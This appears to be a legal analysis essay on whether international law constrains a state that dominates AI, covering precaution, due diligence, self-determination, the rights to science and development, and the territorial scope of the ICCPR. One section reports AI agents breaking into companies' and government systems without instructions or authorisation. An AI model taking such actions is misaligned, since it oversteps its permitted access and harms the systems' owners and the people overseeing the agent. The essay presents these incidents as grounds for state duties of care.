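Governments endorsed the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on environment and development. They agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle now applies well beyond the environment. They cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, and EU court decisions on medicines. They add that the principle was always meant to protect people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings at its center.

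A precautionary principle might only permit governments to regulate, without requiring them to. The paper acknowledges this weaker reading, under which a state could defend an AI safety rule against a complaint that it restricts trade, but favours the stronger one, under which states must regulate. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states sponsoring mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the evidence is insufficient. The European Court of Human Rights relied on precaution when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess industrial risks seriously and to inform the public.

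On this view, a state owes people regulation of AI before the threat materializes, because the right to life requires it to protect life as well as respect it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes a related argument and cites General Comment 36, in which the ICCPR's treaty body interprets the right to life. Under the comment, states should take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private persons and companies, but they need not take measures that would impose a disproportionate burden. A government could therefore still argue about how much regulation is reasonable.

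Druzin and colleagues would go further and make developers prove that their products are safe before selling them. They concede that shifting the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to shift it in the pulp mills case.

Critics of AI regulation say that its costs are certain, while the catastrophe it is meant to prevent is speculative. The legal scholar John McGinnis would wait until regulators know more. One reply is that "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration means choosing the cheapest way to achieve protection, and does not make protection depend on proof that its benefits exceed its costs. Waiting for proof may also be dangerous, as an ambassador from Vanuatu told climate negotiators in 1991: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin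 of safety for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate.

Extinction is an unusual case for the law on duties abroad, because it would kill State A's own citizens too. State A owes its citizens protection of their lives, and rules that protected them from extinction would also protect State B's people, even if State B's people were outside State A's jurisdiction. This argument helps State B's people much less with dangers that fall mainly on them, such as a medical model that State A bans at home but allows its companies to export.

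### Two doubtful steps

The legal status of precaution is not secure enough to support the argument. Druzin and colleagues call it a general principle of international law, but they also cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which found that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as general or customary law. The seabed chamber saw only a "trend" toward custom. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice listed precaution among the principles that guide how states interpret and apply other rules, which gives it legal weight but does not make it a separate duty.

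This helps State A only a little, because the court also agreed that precaution is "an integral part" of due diligence. A government that disregards plausible signs of danger fails to take proper care, whatever the legal status of the precautionary principle, so the argument for regulating AI does not depend on that status. State B would accuse State A of carelessness under the no-harm rule and use precaution to explain why uncertainty is no defense.

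Extending the duty from pollution to AI is harder. Every finding about prevention in the climate opinion concerns harm to the environment. Some of the authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite, including the environmental lawyer Arie Trouwborst, would confine precaution to the environment. The International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences and deliberately left out damage from economic and social policy. An epidemic or a failed power grid could qualify, but lost jobs or a chatbot that repeats State A's propaganda probably would not.

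The Corfu Channel principle covers some of what is missing, because it protects other states' rights in general. Coco and Dias apply it to AI-driven disinformation about elections and medical treatments, which they see as undermining a state's right to be free from foreign intervention and its people's right to self-determination. The principle applies even if private actors are responsible and no government has broken the law by its own conduct. But State B must identify a right that the activity violates, and it has no general right to keep its industries competitive.

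Together, the two steps support a fairly strong duty to prevent AI from causing physical disasters abroad. They do not justify applying the "stringent" climate standard to AI unchanged, because the court relied on settled science and the paper acknowledges that the science on AI catastrophe is unsettled.

A government in a race can also invoke the precautionary principle to defend itself. State A might claim that slowing down would risk catastrophe by letting a careless rival build a dangerous system first. Sunstein has long criticized the principle because it can forbid both action and inaction. But if State A believes its own claim, it has a strong reason to seek an agreement with the rival. The claim also doesn't justify skipping safety tests that would barely delay State A's work.

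### AI agents that enter foreign systems

Events in 2026 made it much easier to foresee harm from AI agents breaking into computer systems. Tsvetelina van Benthem reviews these events in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. Agents built by OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and took over a German website. Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website without instructions or authorization. Anthropic acknowledged that its model Claude had broken into three companies' systems during training, and in September it reported a fourth incident.

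Suppose State A uses an AI agent to defend its networks, and the agent breaks into a ministry in State B on its own initiative. Nobody in State A wanted the intrusion or knew about it. States have a duty to respect one another's sovereignty, which they can breach by violating another state's territorial integrity or by interfering with inherently governmental functions. Van Benthem asks whether a breach requires intent or some other state of mind.

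If State A's AI agent intrudes into State B's systems, State A may be responsible for the intrusion itself, however careful it was. Otherwise, State B has to fall back on due diligence and ask whether State A tested and supervised the agent properly. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a shift in international law toward objective criteria such as effects, causation and foreseeability, which would help State B. On that account, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the state's conduct, and the link between the two must be direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible.

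Governments also disagree about whether respect for sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace. Van Benthem assumes it is. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains that governments differ because a binding rule would protect them from foreign intrusions but also restrict their own cyber operations abroad. State A, with the most capable agents, would have the most to lose from such a rule, so its government may prefer to discuss only due diligence, which leaves more room for excuses.

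Due diligence is the natural standard for companies' agents in any case. A company's intrusion is not automatically an act of State A, but State A must deal with activities on its territory that it knows, or should know, will violate other states' rights. Before 2026, it might have argued that a break-in by a company's agent was unforeseeable. That defense is much weaker now. A state that has learned of several such incidents should at least require developers to contain their agents and report failures.

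### A race run carefully

A government could meet all these requirements and still dominate everyone else. It would pass safety laws, assess its largest projects, write to State B about the risks and then carry on. If an accident happened anyway, State B might receive no compensation, because the International Court of Justice holds a state responsible only if it failed to take the measures within its power, and a harmful result alone does not prove that it did. The court also declined to treat the "polluter pays" principle as part of the law it was applying, although it left open whether some forms of liability without fault are developing. Competition makes the problem worse, because governments in a hurry may come to regard very little testing as reasonable.

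Defenders of the moderate view can reply that those racing to build AI do not set the standard of care. The court says that due diligence "should be determined objectively", and the standard rises with the danger. In the invented example, State A's safety test still left a 0.5 percent chance of harming 10 million people. If another year of work would remove most of that risk, a careful state would need a very good reason to release the model now. If nothing would reduce the risk enough, proper care may mean not building the system. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues cite, already requires its parties to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

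A state can also fail to take care by moving too fast. If State A shortens its tests to stay ahead, the race makes an accident more likely, and State A should have foreseen that. The International Court of Justice expects states to consider how their activities combine with those of others. Applied to AI, this would require State A to consider how its acceleration affects its rivals and to try in good faith to agree on limits with them.

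This answers the objection about reckless racing, provided that someone can see what State A is doing and hold it to the standard. It is a much weaker answer for State A's deliberate conduct, such as refusing to sell chips or demanding that State B change its vote at the United Nations. If State A's systems are safe and State B's hospitals run well on them, State A has met its duty of care, even if State B now depends on those systems too much to risk disagreeing with State A.

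## The view that dominance wrongs whole peoples

Suppose State B's schools teach with State A's AI models, and its treasury uses them to plan the budget. The models never fail, and nobody in State B loses a job, medical treatment or privacy because of them. State B's parliament considers a tax on foreign AI companies but drops the idea because nobody knows what State A would do in return. State A has made no threat, and no resident of State B can show that she has been harmed individually. Supporters of a collective view would still say that State B's people, as a group, have lost control over their future and had a right to keep it. Some political philosophers similarly argue that a person with a kind master is not free, even if the master never gives an order.

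Most human rights belong to individuals, so the claim that AI dominance wrongs whole peoples needs other support. Self-determination belongs to peoples, and the right to development belongs to both peoples and individuals. The right to share in scientific progress belongs to individuals, but a country without its own AI industry can hardly secure it for them without help from abroad.

| Right | Main text | United States | China |
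|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Article 1 of both Covenants | Bound through the ICCPR | Bound through the ICESCR |
| Sharing in scientific progress | Article 15 of the ICESCR | Not a party | Bound |
| Development | 1986 UN Declaration, not binding | Voted against | Voted in favor |

### Self-determination: coercion or dependence

Under Article 1, all peoples have the right to "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". The Covenants do not define a people, but the population of an independent state normally counts as one. A 2007 UN declaration recognizes that Indigenous peoples have this right too, so State B may contain several peoples.

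The duty clause in Article 1 does not mention territory or jurisdiction. In a 1984 general comment, the ICCPR's treaty body said that states have duties toward any people that has been unable to exercise the right to self-determination, not only toward their own. It added that states must not interfere in other countries' internal affairs in ways that harm self-determination. State B's people can therefore make this claim without showing that State A has effective control over anyone.

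It is less clear what would violate the right. Governments developed it mainly to end colonial rule, and State B already has its own constitution and a seat at the United Nations. On a narrow reading, State A would violate Article 1 only through force or coercion, for example by threatening to switch off hospital software unless State B changed its constitution. A separate rule against intervention already covers much of that conduct, so Article 1 would add little.

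Supporters of a wider reading rely on the word "freely". They argue that a people is not pursuing its development freely if every plan depends on a foreign government's goodwill. Their best authority is the International Court of Justice's 2024 advisory opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory. The court said that Palestinians' dependence on Israel for basic goods and services impeded their right to self-determination. But Israel was occupying the territory and its own policies had contributed to the dependence, whereas State B depends on State A because its ministries signed contracts.

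Dependence alone cannot be enough to violate a people's right to self-determination. Most countries import medicines, aircraft or fuel that they could not produce themselves, and Article 1 accepts economic cooperation based on "mutual benefit". If all such trade violated self-determination, nearly every exporting country would be violating it.

A better test is whether State B could end its dependence and whether State A is preventing it from doing so. Renting models is unobjectionable while State B can change suppliers or build its own. State A's position is much weaker if it withholds chips to stop State B from building an alternative, then sets the terms for access to the only models left. *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, raises a similar concern that market concentration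 may keep these countries from shaping their own digital development. No court has applied this distinction to technology, and State A would say that its chip controls had some other purpose.

Article 1 also contains an absolute rule: "In no case may a people be deprived of its own means of subsistence." If State B paid pensions and distributed food through State A's systems, State A might break this rule by suddenly cutting off access, whatever its reasons. State A could reply that a service rented from abroad is not State B's "own" means of subsistence.

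### Whether the right to science requires sharing frontier models

Article 15 of the ICESCR recognizes everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". In General Comment 25, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (2020) interpreted this right to include taking part in science. In the committee's view, Article 15 reinforces the general duty to cooperate, including by helping to create a global environment in which science can advance and people can benefit from it.

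The committee expects richer states to support research and scientific training in developing countries and to share the benefits of science, especially those closely related to other rights such as health. States must also regulate their companies' conduct abroad, as in General Comment 24. The committee calls for international rules on AI and other new technologies, because fragmented national rules could widen the gap between countries.

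This is much closer to a duty to share than anything in Article 1, but it concerns the benefits of science. A clinic in State B can benefit from a diagnostic model over the internet without having the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that would let State B run its own copy. General Comment 25 also endorses precaution, which is a reason not to release the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable) if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

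Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that because the comment is not binding, its influence depends on whether states and others regard it as legitimate. States' response to the pandemic that began as the committee finished its work was discouraging. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that members of the World Trade Organization suspend intellectual property rules for Covid-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. The committee urged states to support a waiver. Members argued for 20 months, then agreed on a narrower waiver for vaccines only. Governments that hesitated to share vaccine technology during a pandemic are unlikely to accept that Article 15 obliges them to share frontier models.

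A duty not to obstruct access has better support. If State A's export rules stopped a university in State B from buying ordinary computing equipment, they would keep scientists there from taking part in research, and State A should have to justify that. In *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) likewise regard trade restrictions that exclude whole nations from AI as a possible obstacle to human rights. They also ask whether some models will become so essential that excluding people from them would itself violate human rights, as others have argued for a right to electricity or internet access. They leave the question open, partly because critics object to creating new human rights.

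Fulfilling the right to science can work against self-determination. If State A gave every clinic in State B free access to its best medical model, it would do a great deal to share the benefits of science, but it would also make State B more dependent, because State A could withdraw access at any time. To give State B control, State A would have to supply models that State B could run on its own computers, and probably train engineers to maintain them. That might be reasonable for a medical model with few dangerous uses, but it would be much riskier for the most powerful general models, because State A could not take back the weights.

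### The right to development and its opponents

The 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development states that every person and all peoples are entitled to take part in, contribute to and enjoy development. It also gives states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. Supporters could argue that State A's dominance is such an obstacle if it kept State B from building an AI industry or choosing its own rules.

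The General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 146 votes to 1. The United States voted against, and eight countries abstained, including Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany. A world conference in Vienna reaffirmed the right to development by consensus in 1993, but that did not make it binding. In October 2023, over the opposition of the United States and European members, the UN Human Rights Council sent the General Assembly a draft covenant that would turn the right into treaty law. Drafts of the text include a duty not to impair the right for people outside a state's territory. That duty would help State B considerably, but the covenant is only a draft, and the governments that oppose it could decline to join.

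The right to development already binds parties to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, under Article 22. The commission that monitors the Charter found that Kenya had violated this article when it evicted the Endorois, an Indigenous people, from their land to create a wildlife reserve. In another case, it found that Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda had violated that right for the people of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The right can therefore apply abroad, but those three governments had sent troops into the country, while State A only sends software.

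Wealthy states have several reasons to resist a legal duty to remove obstacles to development. One is that it could become a duty to transfer money and technology, or to give up influence. South Centre's *Human Security* (2026) describes development as "not a charitable concession but an inalienable human right". It calls for more democracy in the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank), where rich countries have the most votes. The United States has a further reason because, as Kriebitz and colleagues observe, Americans have no constitutional consensus on how far their government must realize social and economic rights even for its own residents.

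A more principled objection is that human rights protect people from governments, while a collective right to development could give governments a claim of their own. A government might displace a minority to build a dam and call the project development. Kriebitz and colleagues acknowledge that states have pursued development through forced assimilation and displacement. The debate has also become tied to other disputes. *SR on the Right to Development* (2025), an account of a Human Rights Council session by the Geneva organization GCHRAGD, describes a divide between states that championed gender equality and states that promoted the right to development.

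The states that have withheld acceptance of the right are largely the ones that would have to pay. Self-interest does not make their legal objection wrong, and without their acceptance it is hard to argue that custom binds a rich State A to a right it has always rejected.

The argument is easier to make against China, which has long supported the right to development. When UN experts on that right discussed AI in October 2025, the states that spoke were Jordan, Venezuela, China, Ecuador, Nigeria and Pakistan, according to UN Geneva (2025). If China became the dominant power, State B could ask it to respect the right. Refusing would embarrass China because of its past statements, though these would not amount to a treaty obligation.

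Those experts, the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development, have since produced a study of AI, cultural rights and development, which the UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled for debate on September 14. Nathan Walker, who wrote the 2025 paper with Kriebitz and others, served on a panel that responded to the study's draft in April 2026, according to *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI* (AI Ethics Lab at Rutgers University, 2026).

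### Cultural harm without a single cause

Kriebitz and colleagues make the most developed attempt to apply collective rights to AI. They start from the well-established law on cultural rights and the more contested right to development, and connect both to self-determination. They then argue that AI systems carry the assumptions of the places where they are built. The European project MELISSA calculates insulin doses from pictures of meals, and its performance varies with eating habits such as fasting during Ramadan. Self-driving software trained on European or North American roads may misjudge how pedestrians cross the street elsewhere.

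These examples involve identifiable patients and pedestrians, so a duty of care could cover them. Harms that come from many systems acting together, which the paper calls "linked to AI", matter more for the collective view. Chatbots work better in English and Mandarin than in Basque, Navajo or Sorbian, which gives speakers of small languages a reason to switch. If a small language declines, no one model is responsible, and it would be hard to name an individual victim because each speaker made her own choice, but the community has still lost part of its culture.

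In *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, Alexandra Xanthaki (2025), the UN special rapporteur on cultural rights, describes how such a decline could reinforce itself. She writes that models reproduce the average patterns in their training data, and later models learn from that output, so each generation has less variety. Companies improve their tools slowly in languages other than English because the work is less profitable. She also warns of "a new form of colonialism" that extracts data instead of natural resources, usually without asking the communities concerned. Her example is clothing prints "inspired" by Maori or Nigerian designs and made without consultation.

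IT for Change's *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study*, written with the Center for Global Digital Justice, similarly warns that AI could prolong a "neo-colonial development project". The comparison with colonialism is apt where companies take cultural material without consent, but less so for State B's government, which, unlike a colony, can still reject a contract or pass its own AI laws. Xanthaki also directs most of her criticism at companies, so State A's clearest failure would be not regulating them. She proposes that companies use creative work only if its owners opt in, and suggests a compensation fund paid for by a tax on large AI platforms. State A might use its lead to prevent State B from adopting such a tax.

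Kriebitz and colleagues report a concern in Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia that the dominance of a few northern states in setting AI standards "may amount to digital colonialism". They think existing instruments offer little protection. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, does not explicitly recognize collective rights. They want nations to be free to choose their own approach to AI and call for a binding international instrument that would cover cultural rights and development and reinforce protection across borders.

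*Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (Kriebitz and Corrigan, 2025) urges the Human Rights Council to start talks on a convention. Article XII of one draft, the Munich Convention, would require states to consider the political, cultural and developmental context when AI crosses borders. The draft would also require the consent of Indigenous peoples and ethnic minorities to how AI systems represent them. According to the paper, more than 50 experts contributed to the draft. Kriebitz and Corrigan helped write it, so their support for it is not independent.

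A call for a new treaty also implies that current law leaves a gap. Kriebitz and colleagues say that states have made little progress in defining what the right to development requires of them on AI, and that nobody has set criteria for when a system becomes influential enough to need a response. Without these criteria, State A cannot tell when popularity abroad becomes a wrong. The paper would be stronger if it relied more on self-determination, which it mentions but barely develops, because that right already binds both the United States and China.

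### AI sovereignty and the people it is meant to serve

If dominance wrongs State B's people, the obvious remedy is for State B to build and control its own AI, though home-grown AI can also serve censorship. Just Security gives several examples. In Thailand, which heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, a government agency launched a language model in 2025 to "understand Thai context and culture". In Vietnam, which imprisons people for critical posts, a member of the ruling Politburo linked AI investment to the country's "historical sovereignty". Russia and Belarus plan to develop AI based on "fundamental and traditional values", a phrase both governments have also used to justify restricting the internet. Iran announced a national AI platform designed to work even if the country were cut off from the global internet.

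The evidence varies in strength. A Just Security article only predicts that Thai censorship will probably affect AI systems in Thailand. The article also accepts that AI sovereignty can have legitimate aims, such as protecting sensitive government data or keeping some of the economic benefits at home. India has planned research into open-source models that can handle its many languages, which is close to what Xanthaki and Kriebitz want.

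Supporters of the collective view reply that self-determination belongs to peoples, not to governments, so a government that trains its national model to hide criticism is also taking away its people's control over their future. Article 5 of both Covenants supports this reply by barring states from using one right to destroy another, and the 1993 Vienna conference declared that a lack of development does not justify restricting human rights. State B's government could therefore object to State A's dominance without gaining any right to censor.

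It is harder to say who could bring the people's claim. In 1990, the ICCPR's treaty body decided a case brought by the chief of the Lubicon Lake Band, an Indigenous people in Canada. It held that individuals could not use its complaints procedure to claim a violation of self-determination, and considered the complaint under the right of minorities to enjoy their own culture instead. A claim that State A had violated State B's self-determination would therefore probably have to come from State B's government, even if that government did not allow free elections. Kriebitz and colleagues warn that AI regulation could become repressive where a state ties cultural identity closely to national identity.

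Foreign dominance may even protect some people. A dissident in State B could be better off with State A's chatbot than with one her own government has censored. That gives State A no right to decide State B's future, but it does mean State B's government should not be able to ban foreign models simply by invoking sovereignty. It would have to justify the ban under the ICCPR, which protects the right to seek information "regardless of frontiers".

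A government that wants AI sovereignty for its people's benefit can show it in how it designs the system. Just Security recommends human rights impact assessments that affected communities can comment on, and strict limits on the data governments collect. It also recommends that systems work with one another and let people move their data between them. This would make it easier for State B to leave a foreign supplier, and for its citizens to leave a system run by their own government.

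## The view that rights duties stop near the border

A government can answer claims like State B's by saying that its human rights treaties do not protect people in other countries. Most lawyers who take this view make an exception for effective control, so a state would owe duties to a prisoner its soldiers hold abroad. The United States says that the ICCPR does not apply outside a state's territory at all. Even where the exception is accepted, it does little for the clerk in State B, because State A does not control the clerk.

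Under either version, State A would still have to observe the no-harm rule and the rule against intervention, but the clerk would have no rights of her own against State A.

### The word "and"

The American argument starts with the wording of Article 2(1), under which a state owes duties to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". On this reading, a person must meet both conditions, so State A owes no duties under the article to someone in State B, even if it has some kind of jurisdiction over her.

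In March 1995, Conrad Harper, then the US State Department's chief lawyer, told the Human Rights Committee, the ICCPR's treaty body, that the Covenant "was not regarded as having extraterritorial application". The department's *Memorandum Opinion on the Geographic Scope of the International Covenant* (2010) quotes this statement, which was a brief answer to a question. Harper added that negotiators had voted to include "within its territory", knowing that the phrase would limit the treaty.

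American officials repeated the position in 2005, 2006 and 2007. In 2006 their delegation told the committee that the Covenant "by its very terms" does not apply outside a party's territory, according to Opinio Juris' *Does the ICCPR Apply Extraterritorially?* (2006). A year later they complained that the committee was turning "and" into "or". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also urged the government to hold to the treaty's "plain language". Among scholars, Michael Dennis and Andre Surena defended a narrow reading in a 2008 article on armed conflict. Their subtitle, "The Gap Between Legal Theory and State Practice", suggests a common complaint on this side that professors and committees describe duties governments have never accepted.

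The drafting history supports the United States' position. In January 1950 the draft covered everyone within a state's "jurisdiction" and did not mention territory. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the UN commission writing the treaty, proposed adding a territorial requirement on behalf of the United States. American forces were then occupying parts of Germany, Austria and Japan, and she did not want the treaty to oblige Congress to legislate for the people there. Greece suggested covering people "either within its territory or subject to its jurisdiction", but she opposed that. Her amendment, which used "and" instead of "or", passed by eight votes to two, with five abstentions. Attempts to delete the territorial requirement failed in 1952 and 1963.

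### A dissent inside the State Department

Harold Koh, who held Harper's old job in 2010, reviewed this history and conceded that the negotiators generally took "and" to require both conditions. But each state undertakes "to respect and to ensure" rights, and Koh thought the phrase "to all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction" belonged only with "ensure". He reasoned that in English a government can ensure rights *to* a person, but it doesn't respect rights *to* a person. The French and Spanish texts have the same structure.

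On Koh's reading, a state must ensure rights only at home but must respect them wherever it exercises authority or effective control over "the person or context at issue". The drafting history supports this reading. Roosevelt proposed her amendment when the draft said only "ensure", and the negotiators added "respect" later, at the request of France and Lebanon. Her examples all concerned passing laws for people whom another government mostly governed. Koh found no evidence that the United States wanted freedom to violate rights abroad through its own agents.

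The grammatical point is weak evidence on its own, because people who add a word to a finished sentence do not always check that it fits. Article 12 is harder for the United States to explain, because it protects the right to enter one's own country, which is of little use to someone who is already there. When Lebanon raised this in 1950, Roosevelt replied that the article would apply "in all cases". Koh also pointed out that the strict reading would let a government torture someone a few yards beyond its border without breaching the Covenant. He called that reading "no longer tenable" and found no record of any administration putting it forward before 1995, three years after the United States ratified the treaty.

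Koh's reading would help State B less than it might hope. Requiring AI companies to test their models before export falls under the duty to ensure rights, which Koh would limit to people in State A. Reading the clerk's messages falls under the duty to respect rights, but that duty would apply only if State A was exercising authority or effective control at the time, and it is doubtful that a scan from a distant data center qualifies.

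In one of Koh's examples, which is closer to AI surveillance, a government acts inside its own territory but harms someone outside it, for instance by interfering with the privacy of a citizen who lives abroad. Koh noted that American officials had appeared to assume that the Covenant covers such cases, although their own reading gives no reason why it should. Article 2(1) refers to where the individual is, whereas a rule based on where the government acts would cover much of what State A does to people in State B, because State A's data centers are on its own territory.

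### The position now

The government never adopted Koh's opinion. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic recounts that it became public through *The New York Times*, along with a second opinion from 2013 in which Koh argued for applying the Convention against Torture abroad. A Just Security post argued that the 2010 opinion had nonetheless already changed what American officials told the committee. Any softening had ended by the time of the climate case at the International Court of Justice, where the United States (2024) repeated in a written statement that a party's duties extend only to people who are "both within their territory and under their jurisdiction", again relying on the drafting history.

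That statement came from the Biden administration. The present administration has shown no sign of a broader view, though it has recently relied on a different argument. In March 2026 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held a hearing on American attacks on boats suspected of carrying drugs. Saul (2026), the UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, reported at least 151 deaths in about 45 attacks in *Human rights situation in extraterritorial security operations*. Saul said that a state must respect the right to life wherever its military activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on it. State Department spokesman Pigott (2026) responded in *IACHR Thematic Hearing On U.S. Counternarcotics Operations In The Caribbean* that the commission had no competence because the matter fell under the law of armed conflict, not human rights law. That argument does not depend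 on borders, but it too would keep a human rights body from examining what a state does abroad.

If China were State A, it could not rely on the word "and", because the only Covenant it has ratified is the ICESCR, which has no such clause. It would have to argue that economic and social rights are territorial by nature. In a second submission in the climate case, the United States (2024) pointed out that the International Court of Justice had called those rights "essentially territorial" in 2004. But in the same opinion the court applied the ICESCR to territory that Israel occupied, so the remark better supports a limit based on control than one at the border.

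### Securing rights where a state governs

Behind the dispute about wording is a practical argument that several negotiators made at the time. Uruguay's delegate said in 1950 that no state could provide judges, police and courts outside its own jurisdiction, so it could guarantee rights only to the people living there. In 1963 Britain doubted that a state should take on responsibilities toward people over whom it had no authority. These delegates had in mind a division of labor in which everyone has one government responsible for them if every state looks after the people in its territory. When the Philippines asked about an American denied her rights abroad, Roosevelt said that the United States would insist that the other country honor its own obligations. If that country had not joined the Covenant, the United States could only use diplomacy.

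The division makes sense for many of the problems in State B. Its government licenses the clinics and can refuse to buy a triage system it has not tested. State A cannot send inspectors into State B's hospitals without permission, and State B's voters would probably resent the attempt. But State A can stop reading people's messages in State B without having courts or police there, so the practical argument does not excuse it from the duty to respect their privacy. The division also assumes that State B's government is free to govern. If State A threatens to cut off access to its models whenever State B's parliament proposes a tax, it weakens the government that it says should protect the clerk.

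A related argument is that a government answers first to its own people, who elect it and pay for it. The United States made a version of this argument to the UN's privacy rapporteur when explaining its position on surveillance safeguards for Americans and for foreigners. Besides the wording of the ICCPR and the practice of other states, it cited the danger that officials could misuse surveillance for domestic political purposes. The danger is real, because a government that reads the opposition's mail may be able to use it to stay in power, while reading the mail of a clerk in State B would not usually help it do so.

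This is a good reason to give citizens extra protection, but not to deny foreigners any protection at all. State A may build hospitals at home before it pays for any in State B, but that priority does not entitle it to damage State B's existing hospitals. Elections also do little to protect people who cannot vote in them. If State A pressures State B into a concession that benefits State A's voters, those voters may reward their government for it.

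Defenders of the narrow view worry most that duties would have no clear limit if affecting people were enough to create them. The United States told the court that there is "no support" for the idea that a state owes human rights obligations to "all individuals across the globe". A state that dominated AI would affect nearly all of them. As with the Maastricht Principles, the worry is better founded for duties to help than for duties not to harm.

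The same submission makes a better argument, about problems that no state can solve alone. A government can stop its police from killing people and can build schools, but it cannot protect its population from climate change unless other countries also cut their emissions. The Americans argued that human rights law was not designed to organize that kind of reciprocal action. They were writing about greenhouse gases, but the speed of AI development is a similar problem. If State A slowed down alone, people in State B might face the same dangers from a rival's models a few months later. An agreement among the leading states would protect those people better than a claim against one state. The argument does not apply to spying and extortion, which State A can stop without anyone else's cooperation.

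The United States also denied that human rights law generally requires states to regulate private companies. It said the right to life would otherwise become a duty to regulate almost everything, including how people construct buildings and manufacture goods. When governments want such a duty, they write it into the treaty, as in the convention against racial discrimination, which requires them to end discrimination "by any persons, group or organization". If this is correct, State A's weak safeguards would not violate the ICCPR even if a model killed people in State A.

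That result is hard to reconcile with the word "ensure". According to Koh, the duty to ensure is widely understood to include protecting people from violations by others. The negotiators wanted "respect" and "ensure" to mean different things. France's delegate insisted in 1950 that a state should guarantee people's enjoyment of their rights and also respect those rights itself. If "ensure" covered only the state's own conduct, it would add little to "respect".

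Finally, the United States objects that committees and UN experts cannot create duties that governments never accepted, and that anyone who wants a broader treaty should propose an amendment. State B cannot treat a general comment as legislation, but the American reading is only one party's opinion and does not bind the others.

### Leading for the sake of rights

Some supporters of a national lead in AI say that human rights are the reason to want one. They argue that some state will set the terms for advanced AI, and that if a state that respects rights falls behind, a repressive one may take its place. People in State B would then live with censored chatbots and imported surveillance. On this argument, State A protects the clerk by staying ahead, whether or not any treaty obliges it to.

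The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, provides evidence for and against this view. He thinks AI regulation can serve human rights only if a government has the practical ability to make and enforce rules for AI companies, a large share of the technology, and a commitment to rights that limits both the state and the market. By his account, China, the United States and the European Union each have at most two of these.

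| Government | Ability to enforce rules | Share of the technology | Commitment to rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Strong | Large | Gives way to party control |
| United States | Weak and fragmented | Largest | Serious deficits |
| European Union | Detailed laws, partial leverage | Small | Strongest of the three |

China's record supports the fear of a repressive country leading in AI. Its authorities have used facial recognition, predictive policing and compulsory phone software to monitor Xinjiang's Muslim minorities, about 12 million people. According to Carnegie Endowment research that Risse cites, at least 75 countries were using Chinese AI surveillance technology by 2019. He argues that these exports spread a way of governing, because their makers design them to show the state as much as possible and build in few protections.

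Europe's position shows why a government that cares about rights might also want powerful AI. The EU has adopted the most developed rules, but American and Chinese companies build most of the systems those rules cover. Risse recommends serious European investment in computing power and advanced models, since otherwise the EU would regulate only "the margins of the technology".

The American record is a problem for the argument, because the United States is the most likely candidate for a rights-respecting leader. More than 140 countries have national data protection laws, but the United States has no comprehensive federal one. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded an order that had required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Risse also finds serious deficits in the country's commitment to rights. American and Chinese failings are not equivalent,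 and someone in State B could reasonably prefer to depend on an American company. But the argument works only if the leader can be relied on to respect foreigners' rights, and on Risse's evidence neither the United States nor China, the two countries closest to dominance, can be.

The argument also doesn't show that State A needs the power to set terms for State B. To stop a repressive state from setting the terms, State A only has to keep up with it, or perhaps stay a little ahead. Supporters can answer that rough equality might not last, especially if AI speeds up AI research and a small lead grows quickly. That is a serious reason to want a margin of safety over a rival, but not to want influence over State B's taxes or its vote at the United Nations.

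### Good intentions and one-sided restraint

Even if State A had an excellent record, a promise to use its power well would not be a legal justification, because people have rights so that their safety does not depend on the good character of whoever holds power. Dominance makes this more important because it would by definition last, and governments change. Trump, for example, rescinded the 2023 order within days of taking office. The people of State B could come to depend on a government quite unlike the one that made the promise.

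This argument also fits oddly with the narrow reading of the treaties. State A would be claiming to seek power for the sake of the clerk's rights while denying that she has any rights against it. It could remove the contradiction by accepting a duty to respect rights abroad, roughly as Koh proposed, and by letting others examine its conduct. The United States has been moving the other way. On November 10, 2026, it failed for the second time to take part in the review of its record that every UN member undergoes, which no country had done in the review's nearly 20 years, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026).

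Supporters of an AI lead reply that law restraining only the states willing to obey it may leave people worse protected than no law at all. A broad reading of the ICCPR would bind the United States but not China. If American restraint allowed China to take the lead, people in State B could lose more privacy than the treaty had protected. The ICESCR has the opposite imbalance, because it binds China but not the United States.

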